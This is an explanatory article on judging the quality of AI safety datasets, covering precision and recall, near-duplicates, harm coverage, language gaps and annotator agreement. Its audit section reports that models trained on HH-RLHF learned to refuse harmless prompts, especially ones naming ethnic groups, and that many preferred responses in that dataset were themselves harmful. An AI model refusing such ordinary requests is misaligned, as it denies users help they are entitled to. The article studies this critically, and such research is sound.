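# How to Measure the Quality of an AI Safety Dataset

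## What a safety dataset contains and what quality means

An AI safety dataset is a collection of prompts, responses or conversations, usually labeled for harm, that developers use to train or test AI systems for safety. Most well-known ones concern language models, the systems behind chatbots. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) found 144 open datasets of this kind published between June 2018 and December 2024, 59 of them in 2024. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks (datasets and procedures for testing) released between 2018 and 2026.

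Developers use these datasets in three ways. The first is to train a guard model, which classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe so that a chatbot's operator can block the unsafe ones. The second is to train the chatbot's own behaviour. This requires either examples of good refusals for the chatbot to imitate or a preference dataset, in which each prompt has two responses and a label marking the better one. Developers often use the preferences to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score higher. The third is evaluation, where a tester gives the prompts to a finished model and counts the failures.

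Most safety datasets are for evaluation. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 datasets, of which 112 were for evaluation only and just 6 consisted of good interactions collected specifically for training. Some releases serve more than one purpose. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits its 58,928 examples into 56,653 for training a guard model and 2,275 for testing one. About a third of the training examples concern finance, medicine and law, and experts in those fields labelled the test examples.

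### The parts of a record

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to guess a neighbour's wi-fi password, and the chatbot declines and suggests asking the neighbour for guest access. A dataset for guard models might store the exchange like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A request for ways to guess a neighbour's wi-fi password |
| Response | A refusal, with the suggestion to ask for guest access |
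| Prompt label | Harmful |
| Response label | Harmless |
| Refusal label | Yes |
| Category | Unauthorised access |

The category comes from a harm taxonomy, a list of defined harm categories that the dataset's makers use to write and label its items. Often a language model wrote the text. The model that produced a prompt or response is called the generator, and a model that assigns labels in place of a person is called a judge. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the basic form of a preference record, which instead contains a prompt, two model-written responses, and a crowdworker's choice between them.

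Eight public datasets come up again and again in research on safety data:

- HH-RLHF is a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers converse with a model and pick the more helpful of two responses at each step or, if their task was to provoke the model, the more harmful one.
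- BeaverTails, by Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, pairs questions with answers, labels them in 14 harm categories, and ranks the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.
- PKU-SafeRLHF is a later sibling of BeaverTails. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, labelled 265,000 question-answer pairs in 19 categories and at three levels of severity.
- WildGuardMix has 92,000 examples for training and testing guard models. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, gave it separate labels for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.
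- Aegis is a guard-training dataset from Nvidia. For its second version Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, collected 34,248 samples and let annotators mark doubtful cases "Needs Caution".
- ToxicChat consists of 10,166 real user prompts to the open-source chatbot Vicuna, of which Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, found about 7% toxic.
- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, is a test set of 520 harmful instructions.
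- HarmBench is a test set of 510 harmful behaviours. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built it to compare jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, and defences against them.

Labels in these datasets apply to different parts of an exchange. BeaverTails annotators judged the question and answer together, so the refusal in the wi-fi example would make the whole pair safe. In WildGuardMix, the prompt would count as harmful and the response as harmless. Aegis annotators labelled whole conversations and would probably have marked this one unsafe because of the question; a panel of three language models then judged the response separately. The same exchange can therefore be correctly labelled "safe" in one dataset and "unsafe" in another, so combining the two for training adds noise.

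Dataset sizes also need careful reading, because a headline count can include the same item more than once. BeaverTails has a headline count of 333,963 question-answer pairs with safety labels, but several people labelled each pair, and the count includes the repeats. The dataset has 99,734 distinct pairs, which come from 16,851 distinct prompts.

### The basic scores

Most tests of guard models count two kinds of mistake, which are missing harmful prompts and blocking benign ones. Suppose a guard scores ten prompts from 0 to 1 by how harmful they look. The four harmful prompts get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The six benign ones get 0.7, 0.55, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the operator blocks everything above 0.5, the guard catches three harmful prompts, misses one, and blocks two benign ones.

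Precision is the share of blocked prompts that are harmful:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.60

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard blocks:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

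The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the guard blocks, 2 out of 6.

All of these depend on the threshold. If the operator raises it to 0.75, the guard blocks only the two highest-scoring prompts, both harmful. Precision rises to 1.0, recall falls to 0.5, and F1 is still 0.67, although a user would notice the difference. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. In the example, the harmful prompt scores higher in 20 of the 4 × 6 = 24 possible pairs, so AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5.

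Real guards can have a much larger gap between precision and recall than this one. Lin and colleagues measured a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7% for OpenAI's moderation tool on ToxicChat, so it was usually right when it flagged something but missed most of what it should have flagged. HateBERT, an older classifier for abusive language, had the opposite problem, with a precision of 6.3% and a recall of 77.3%. Both had a poor F1 (20.6% and 11.6%), and an operator could not tell from F1 alone which problem to expect.

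Comparing texts with each other takes a different tool. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a text in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but this example uses two to show the arithmetic. Suppose the ten-prompt set includes "How do I pick a lock?" at (3, 4), "What's the way to open a lock without a key?" at (4, 3), and a question about baking bread at (−4, 3). Each vector has length 5. The two lock questions have a similarity of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The first lock question and the bread question have a similarity of (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0.

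A near-duplicate is an item whose similarity to another exceeds a stated threshold. The lock questions are near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.95 but not at 0.99. There is no standard threshold, and Golchin and Wetter (2026) tried values from 0.7 to 0.99 in *Intent Laundering*.

### Quality relative to purpose

Researchers define data quality differently. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, found that nearly all of them take it to mean at least that the data are correct or clean, but some also include diversity while others treat it as a separate property. For safety data, I think quality also depends on what a developer wants the data for, because the same property can be a fault for one purpose and not matter for another.

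Repeated prompts can distort a measured failure rate. Suppose 30 of the 100 harmful prompts in a test set are rewordings of one request. The model refuses all 30 and complies with 14 of the other 70, so the tester reports a failure rate of 14%. If the set kept only one of those rewordings, the same model's failure rate would be 14 out of 71, or about 20%. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, removed every query with a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more to one already accepted, to keep near-identical phrasings from dominating the set.

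Repetition may do little harm in training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained one model on repeated passes through a safety corpus of 219 million tokens (words or pieces of words), up to 500 million tokens, and another on a single pass. During later training, safety measured on AdvBench fell by 7.2 percentage points with repetition and 7.9 without, compared with 11.8 for a model trained on web text instead. But this experiment repeated the whole corpus evenly, whereas thirty rewordings of one request would also skew the mix of topics. The researchers had to be much stricter in testing, where they excluded 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts from the results because they overlapped with the safety corpus.

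A test set can also have too few benign prompts to measure false alarms. A guard that blocks every prompt would score perfect precision and perfect recall on HarmBench, because HarmBench contains no benign prompts. Mazeika and colleagues filtered out requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. That suits their purpose, which is to measure how often an attack draws out behaviour that hardly anyone would want from a model.

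To measure whether a model refuses harmless requests, the tester needs benign prompts, preferably ones that look dangerous. Rao and colleagues give the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. A refusal and a correct answer are both harmless, so a harm label cannot distinguish them, and the dataset also needs a refusal label. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) extends this approach with matched sets of benign, dual-use and malicious prompts about the same task.

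The proportion of harmful items also matters. A guard that catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 5% of benign ones would have a precision of about 0.96 and an F1 of about 0.93 on a set with 55% harmful items, roughly the unsafe share in BeaverTails. On a set with 7%, as in ToxicChat, its precision would drop to about 0.58 and its F1 to 0.70, because there are many more benign prompts it can wrongly block. A balanced set provides plenty of harmful examples for training, but the results on the 7% set are more relevant to an operator who wants to know how many real users the guard will wrongly block.

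HH-RLHF involved a trade-off of this sort. Crowdworkers on the provocation task kept choosing the worse response, so those conversations got worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues wanted to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but they warned that the result was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior".

### Measuring the data and measuring the model

An intrinsic measure is a score that a researcher computes from the dataset alone, such as the share of near-duplicates or the rate at which labellers agree. To compute an extrinsic measure, the researcher trains or tests a model with the dataset and scores the outcome. Golchin and Wetter make nearly the same distinction when they study AdvBench and HarmBench "in isolation" and "in practice".

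Intrinsic measures are easy to compute and repeat, but a dataset can score well on them and still be useless for training. For example, ten thousand very different prompts with random labels would score well on diversity and train a useless guard. Extrinsic measures come closer to what a developer cares about. However, a model's score also reflects its size, its earlier training and the training method, so a good guard is only indirect evidence of good data.

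The guard model that Ji and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, reached 93% accuracy, compared with 88% for Meta's Llama Guard 2. But these are two finished models, which can differ in more than their training data. Lin and colleagues came closer to comparing data by training the same small language model, RoBERTa-base, separately on ToxicChat and six older toxicity datasets, then testing each version on ToxicChat. Training on ToxicChat gave an F1 of 72.1%, and the best of the older datasets gave 51.6%. ToxicChat still had an advantage, because its training and test data came from the same pool of conversations.

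Holding the model fixed raises a further problem, which is that the answer can depend on which model it is. The PKU-SafeRLHF researchers fine-tuned three generations of the Alpaca model on BeaverTails and on their own dataset, then measured how often the tuned model beat the untuned one on harmlessness:

| Model | Tuned on BeaverTails | Tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 83.7% | 86.5% |
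| Alpaca 2 | 63.8% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 77.1% | 92.5% |

PKU-SafeRLHF does better each time, but by 3 points in one case and 30 in another. BeaverTails, the older dataset, comes closest on the first model, possibly because its answers came from the original Alpaca-7B. A single figure for the gap between the two datasets would hide how much it varies.

### Why popularity is a poor guide

A dataset's popularity is a poor substitute for measuring its quality. Researchers in 2026 examined 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and hallucination, and could run only 39% of the code repositories without modification. A paper's citation count had a correlation of 0.73 with the h-index of its most prominent author, a measure of how much other researchers cite that person. Papers with runnable code attracted more citations than papers with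 no accessible code, but the researchers found no other significant correlation between adoption and standard measures of code quality.

Those results concern code, and a benchmark with clumsy code could still hold excellent data. AdvBench is more worrying because the problem is in its data. Golchin and Wetter counted over 5,700 papers citing AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives. *Intent Laundering* also reports that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 items are near-identical to another item at a similarity threshold of 0.95. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless calls the items 520 "distinct" behaviours, and gives AdvBench's "standardized and diverse distribution" as the reason for sampling from it.

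## Coverage: whether the dataset represents the harms it claims to

Even if AdvBench's 520 items were all distinct, they could leave out most of the harms a tester cares about. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. Nobody can observe "safety" directly, so testers choose a set of prompts to represent it, then use the refusal rate as a measure of the model's behaviour on those prompts. Either step can go wrong. For example, if the harmful prompts share stock phrases, a model may pass by recognising the phrases.

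Coverage is one condition of construct validity. It concerns which harms a dataset includes, whereas diversity concerns how different its items are from each other. Suppose a developer's policy lists five harms: fraud, weapons, self-harm, privacy violations and hate. A dataset of 1,000 very different fraud prompts is diverse but covers one harm in five. A dataset with 200 rewordings of a single request for each harm covers all five and has almost no diversity. A simple coverage score is:

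coverage = listed categories with at least n items / all listed categories

Coverage can be measured as the share of harms on a list that have at least n prompts in the dataset. If the list has five harms, a dataset with 996 fraud prompts and one prompt for each of the other four scores 100% at n = 1 and 20% at n = 50. The choice of list matters more than the choice of n, because the list has to come from outside the dataset.

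### What safety benchmarks test

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched preprints and papers from machine learning, language processing and AI ethics conferences for words such as "safety", "bias" and "red teaming", and kept the papers that introduced a benchmark. They coded these in batches, found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks, and continued to 210 to confirm this.

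Of the 210, 170 test only known risks that their makers defined in advance, such as toxicity or a fixed set of jailbreaks. Another 33 look for new forms of familiar risks, for instance by automatically mutating prompts. Five cover problems that researchers have documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treat as safety problems, and only two look for risks that nobody had anticipated.

The review also found that 166 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions, so a mild insult can count as much as working instructions for a weapon. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Only 72 state which risks they omit.

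These counts are approximate because the sample was not random. Yu and colleagues sampled until no new patterns appeared, and they describe the figures as indicative trends. Testing known risks is still useful, since a model that fails on them is plainly not ready. But passing doesn't show that a model is safe in general, and about two-thirds of the benchmarks do nothing explicit to prevent readers from concluding that it does.

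### Weighting harms by how often they come up

A benchmark with equal numbers of prompts per category also hides how often each harm arises in practice. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024. Its refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on regulatory risk categories, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user queries to chatbots.

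The table in their main text has an error. For violence and extremism it gives a refusal rate of 0.806, a prevalence of 7.9 × 10⁻³ and a product of 1.15 × 10⁻², but those factors give about 1.5 × 10⁻³. For sexual content it gives 0.848, 5.93 × 10⁻² and 1.2 × 10⁻³, where the product should be about 9.0 × 10⁻³. Their appendix reveals the cause, which is that the main table swaps the two categories' refusal rates and products. With the appendix's refusal rates, every row works out:

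| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Product | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 7.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 5.93 × 10⁻² | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 11,500 |

The model fails about nine times as often on sexual prompts as on self-harm prompts. After weighting, the gap is about a thousandfold.

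This arithmetic assumes that the benchmark's prompts are about as hard to refuse as real prompts in the same category. It also treats every answered query as a failure, although some of WildChat's sexual content may be fiction that an operator would allow. A homework helper would also receive a different mix of queries from WildChat's. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and say they want to show orders of magnitude.

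Weighting by prevalence understates rare, severe harms. Suppose one query in ten million seeks real help with a biological weapon, and the model answers half of them. The product is 5 × 10⁻⁸, about 230,000 times smaller than the figure for sexual content, even though a single success could do more damage than all the rest. The prevalence would also be hard to measure. At that rate, a collection the size of WildChat has about a 90% chance of containing no such query, and a measured prevalence of zero makes the product zero however badly the model behaves. Attackers can also raise the prevalence by asking more often once they learn that a model answers.

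The obvious fix is to add a severity term, which Yu and colleagues try for copyright. They use GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on HarmBench's copyright items and assume that 1% of queries are relevant jailbreaks, although no good estimate exists, and that about 0.2% of infringements lead to litigation. With 3.65 million queries a year and a typical court award of $31,591, the expected liability is about $14,000, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. An award near the top of the historical range, $2.9 million, would make the expected liability about 90 times larger. The estimate depends heavily on severity even for copyright, where court records exist, and for a biological attack the severity figure would be mostly guesswork.

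Weighted scores can also reflect a product's popularity more than its behaviour. In a trial benchmark on the mental health of US teenagers, the same researchers found that gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 both gave substandard replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. The estimated burden of harm was 14 times larger for the GPT model, mainly because the calculation used a platform share of 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. The burden estimate could help a health agency decide where to act first, but it's a poor way to choose between models. Prevalence seems a sensible guide to how many prompts a dataset should include for each common harm, provided that severe harms have a fixed minimum.

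### Purposes and languages

Röttger and colleagues had catalogued 144 safety datasets as of 17 December 2024. Of these, 53 cover several aspects of safety, 33 measure social bias, 25 address one narrow aspect such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and 23 concern ethical or social values. The other 10 include moderation datasets and prompts from public hacking competitions. Bias was the main subject in the early years, and jailbreaks became a common one only from August 2023. Gaps in old datasets can carry over to new ones, because 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their items from earlier ones.

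The language gap is larger. Of the 144 datasets, 113 are only in English, ten are only in Chinese, and five are each in a single other language. The remaining 16 combine English with other languages. One dataset covers 106 languages by automatic translation from English, while the other 143 together cover 31.

Later reviews found many more languages but a similar skew. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) examined 43 studies published up to June 2025 and counted 111 languages. About 90% of the datasets included at least one language from the best-resourced group, such as French or Chinese, and under 8% included one with almost no digital presence. The review also found that many datasets consist of machine-translated English prompts, which can contain translation errors and miss local harms. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*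 (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviewed 50 studies and reached the same conclusion about local harms.

A count of languages can hide gaps, because a dataset might cover Hausa and cover self-harm without containing anything about self-harm in Hausa. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets separately for Hausa, Swahili and French. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili. In one project that put Hausa and Swahili through the same steps, some of the Hausa material fell below the project's own threshold for translation quality, while the Swahili passed comfortably. The audit also found a careful Swahili test that covered fraud and data leaks but not self-harm or hate. A developer who read only that Swahili "has been tested" could easily miss that omission.

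A dataset can cover a category of harm but lack the local terms for it. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) searched the 80,587 distinct prompts in 12 English safety datasets for 20 terms related to harms in Bangladesh. These included *yaba* (pills of methamphetamine and caffeine) and bKash, a mobile payment service that fraudsters often target. Of the 240 combinations of term and dataset, 239 had no matches. The exception was "dowry", which appeared in PKU-SafeRLHF with no connection to Bangladesh. "Methamphetamine" appeared 290 times, so a check by category would have shown drugs as well covered.

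It is less clear how much the missing words matter. Islam and colleagues tested 18 models and counted responses that were at least partly harmful. The rate was 50% for direct English requests, 63% for Bengali requests in the style of a newspaper investigation, and 46% for requests in casual Bengali mixed with English. Both kinds of Bengali request use the same missing vocabulary, so writing style must explain much of the difference. A dataset for Bengali speakers therefore needs to cover a range of writing styles as well as harms.

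### The audit of HH-RLHF

Similar gaps exist within English. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited HH-RLHF, which by then had over 1,000 citations and had been used to help train more than 200 models. Its makers had deliberately given crowdworkers no definition of harm, hoping to get varied attacks. The auditors examined what the crowdworkers wrote, what kinds of response they preferred, and what models learned from the dataset.

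The auditors first grouped the provocation prompts with k-means clustering, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups by similarity. Nine of the ten groups concerned recognisable harms, including drugs, theft, violence, invasions of privacy and racist abuse. The auditors called the tenth group irrelevant, and it included a question about whether time only flows forward. HH-RLHF would therefore do well on a simple count of topics, but it has no severity labels, so a joke about alphabet soup carries the same weight as a question about a violent crime.

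The responses had a bigger problem. The auditors read 400 conversations to draw up categories, then labelled 4,200 of the responses that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful, about a tenth of the total:

| Preferred response | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsensical, confused, or repeats the question | 44.5% |
| Harmful: answers the request, or voices harmful views | 43.7% |

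So the dataset has plenty of harmful requests and few good answers to them. The quality of those answers matters a great deal because the training method in the audit, direct preference optimisation, began by fine-tuning the model to imitate the preferred responses. If the data were used only to compare responses, a preferred response could be bad as long as it was better than the alternative. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because the auditors did the labelling themselves and labelled each conversation only once.

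In a count of 50 identity terms across the dataset, "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the provocation part, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpful part, where people asked about things like cooking and holidays. A model might learn from this to associate some groups with danger.

To test the idea, the auditors trained three older models that had not had extensive safety training. Each learned from the helpful part alone, from the full dataset, or from the full dataset minus every conversation whose prompt contained an identity term. They then measured refusals on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. Each cell gives the refusal rate for safe prompts, then for unsafe ones:

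| Model | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

Training on the full dataset made all three models refuse far more unsafe prompts, but also many more safe ones. The increase in refusals of safe prompts was uneven across identity groups. A second test put each identity term into safe versions of the same questions about discrimination. GPT-2 Large refused 92% of the prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

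The filtering experiment only partly supports the idea that the imbalance of terms caused this. Filtering reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost every identity term, as the auditors expected. On XSTest as a whole, though, it slightly increased them for Pythia, and all three models also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so some of the improvement may come from models refusing less in general. The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they probably counted some confused replies as refusals. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 Large used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, sometimes to say that it didn't understand the question. Training on the provocation part would likely produce such replies, since 44.5% of the preferred responses the auditors labelled there were unhelpful.

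The auditors then surveyed 100 prominent papers citing HH-RLHF. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often describing it as an unavoidable part of making models safe. Some conflict is real, because a fully helpful model would also help with a murder. But the two goals don't conflict when a model refuses a harmless question because it names an ethnic group. A dataset with more ordinary conversations about those groups might well prevent such refusals.

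### Mapping several datasets at once

An auditor can also compare datasets with each other instead of with a list. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, pooled prompts from Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, WildGuardMix, AILuminate (an industry benchmark) and a dataset from the company Gretel. They turned each prompt into an embedding, compressed the embeddings to two dimensions with a method called UMAP, and grouped the points by k-means. They judged the grouping by its silhouette score, which for each point is:

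silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the point's average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A point with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6. Scores near 1 mean the clusters are well separated, and scores near 0 mean they overlap. The best setup averaged 0.47, a moderate separation.

The prompts were grouped into six clusters, which GPT-4 named from sample prompts using the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy. Gretel's prompts concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. A developer could use these clusters to find a second dataset that covers harms the first one misses.

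But those two datasets also have by far the longest prompts, with medians above 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the others. The map may therefore partly reflect length and style, as Bennion and colleagues acknowledge. The silhouette score also describes the data after UMAP has compressed it, which can distort distances. Most seriously, the map can only show gaps in one dataset relative to the others. If all five omit a harm, the map won't show that it is missing.

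*PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a variant that takes less work because it clusters the names of risk categories instead of the prompts. This can help reconcile taxonomies, which Krasnodębska and colleagues found to range from one category to 44, with inconsistent names and definitions. But it can't show whether the prompts in a category belong there.

### Whether any list of harms can be neutral

A coverage score requires a list of harms, and critics argue, with good evidence, that no such list is neutral. Yu and colleagues point out that whether a remark is hate speech depends on who says it to whom, so a category name isn't enough to decide. They also cite research in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did. When people disagree like this, a benchmark with one label per item can record only one view, and if its makers choose the label by majority vote, they may overrule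 the people most exposed to the harm.

The usual reply is that readers can check a dataset's coverage against a stated policy even if they think the policy is misguided. AIR 2024 compared three earlier benchmarks with its list of regulatory categories and found that the most comprehensive covered 71% of them. The omissions included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected groups. The same approach can accommodate local differences. Islam and colleagues tied each of their 17 categories to a Bangladeshi statute or a documented institutional source, and Lemofouet and colleagues describe ML-Bench, which draws on regional regulations to test models in 14 languages.

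The reply succeeds only for the limited claim that a dataset covers a particular policy. A developer can show this, and critics can then debate the policy openly. The same method can't show that a dataset covers harm in general, because regulators overlook things too. Yu and colleagues criticize AIR 2024 for giving little coverage to risks outside its regulatory sources. Many benchmarks can't support even the limited claim, since only 79 of the 210 in their review base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

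## Label agreement and label error

After a developer chooses a list of harms, people or models must decide which items fall under it, and they often disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026), five language models labeled BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons. Each pair of models disagreed on between 10% and 20% of the answers.

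Dataset makers usually report how often their labellers agreed, as evidence that the labels are reliable. The strength of that evidence depends on how they calculate agreement and why the labellers disagreed.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Take two raters who label the same 1,000 prompts:

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 20 | 30 |
| Rater A: safe | 30 | 920 |

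Raw agreement is the share of items to which both raters give the same label:

raw agreement = (20 + 920) / 1,000 = 0.94

Most of that 94% comes from prompts that both raters considered safe. Each rater flags 50 prompts, or 5%. If they had picked those prompts at random, they would still have agreed on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 of the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement:

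kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Here the observed disagreement is 0.06. The expected disagreement is calculated from the pool of all 2,000 labels, of which 100 are "harmful" and 1,900 "safe". Two labels drawn at random from this pool differ about 9.5% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.095, again about 0.37. With two raters and many items, the two measures usually give similar values. Alpha is more flexible because it works for any number of raters and answer options, as Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) point out in *GRASP*. For example, if two of three raters call a prompt harmful and the third calls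 it safe, two of the three pairs disagree.

Now suppose the dataset is balanced. The raters agree on 470 harmful prompts and 470 safe ones, and each flags 30 that the other doesn't. Raw agreement is still 94%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa rises to (0.94 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.88.

The higher kappa reflects a real difference in the labels. In the first dataset, at least one rater flagged 80 prompts and they agreed on only 20 of them. In the balanced one they agreed on 470 out of 530. But kappa is a poor guide to how careful the raters were. Imagine two raters who each mislabel 5% of items, independently and at random. They would agree on 90.5% of items in any dataset, but their expected kappa would depend on the share of harmful items:

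| Dataset | Harmful share | Expected kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A set with very few harmful items | 1% | 0.14 |
| ToxicChat test prompts | 13% | 0.65 |
| Aegis test prompts | 65% | 0.80 |

The last two shares come from *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), which counts both toxic prompts and jailbreak attempts in ToxicChat as harmful.

Kappas from datasets with different harm rates are not directly comparable. For example, *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov et al., 2026) reports a kappa of 0.786 for three people who labelled responses to nine kinds of jailbreak. A developer whose raters reached 0.5 on ordinary chat logs couldn't conclude that those raters had done worse work. Dataset makers could prevent many such misleading comparisons by publishing the counts behind each kappa.

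### What low agreement can mean

Even a fair comparison of kappas leaves open why the raters disagreed. There are at least four possible causes, and each needs a different remedy:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless raters | Someone gives every item the same label | Discard those labels and collect new ones |
| An unclear policy | The policy bans "offensive language" but leaves open whether a history lesson may quote it | Write down a ruling |
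| Missing context | A user asks how to open a locked car, and nobody knows whose car it is | Show more of the conversation, or allow "can't tell" |
| A real difference of view | Some raters accept a chatbot recommending tea for a cough and others consider it unsafe medical advice | Keep the separate labels, or decide openly whose view counts |

Most dataset makers settle disagreements by majority vote. This corrects for occasional carelessness, because two attentive raters outvote a careless one. But when the policy is unclear, the label becomes whichever reading was more common among the raters, and when raters have a real difference of view, the minority's answer is lost.

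### Experts, crowds and groups of raters

Much of the research on these differences uses DICES, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DICES Dataset*. Most datasets have three to five raters per conversation, but in the more closely studied part of DICES, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. They later removed 19 raters, including some who had worked suspiciously fast and some who had given every conversation the same label. A larger part of the dataset has 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people in the United States and India.

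The 350 conversations also have expert labels. One trust-and-safety specialist labelled each conversation, and a pool of five checked the result. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%.

The crowd's leniency is a little surprising, because a rater who answered yes to any one of 16 questions counted as calling the conversation unsafe. The experts may have known the policy better, since they came from the staff who write the guidelines for raters, or ordinary people may worry less about some of the things the policy prohibits. The 34% figure alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

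Oesterling and colleagues tried to separate such causes using only the labels. They had a language model mark which concepts appeared in each DICES conversation, such as "the model changes the subject". They then fitted a short set of rules to each rater's labels, of the form "unsafe if these concepts occur together", and looked for rules that a rater seemed to follow but the experts didn't. In an earlier check on BeaverTails, they told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered the difference.

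On DICES, some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. They had misread the task, which was to judge the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attributed these objections to an unclear policy, which didn't say whether changing the subject was good enough.

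The fitted rules can show a pattern in someone's labels, but a researcher still has to decide whether the pattern reflects a mistake or an opinion. All three patterns also involve raters who were stricter than the experts, while most of the 34% mismatch comes from a crowd that was more lenient.

Prabhakaran and colleagues test for differences between groups with a ratio:

group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

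A value well above 1 means members agree with each other more than with outsiders. To check that this isn't luck, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and count how often a random group scores as high.

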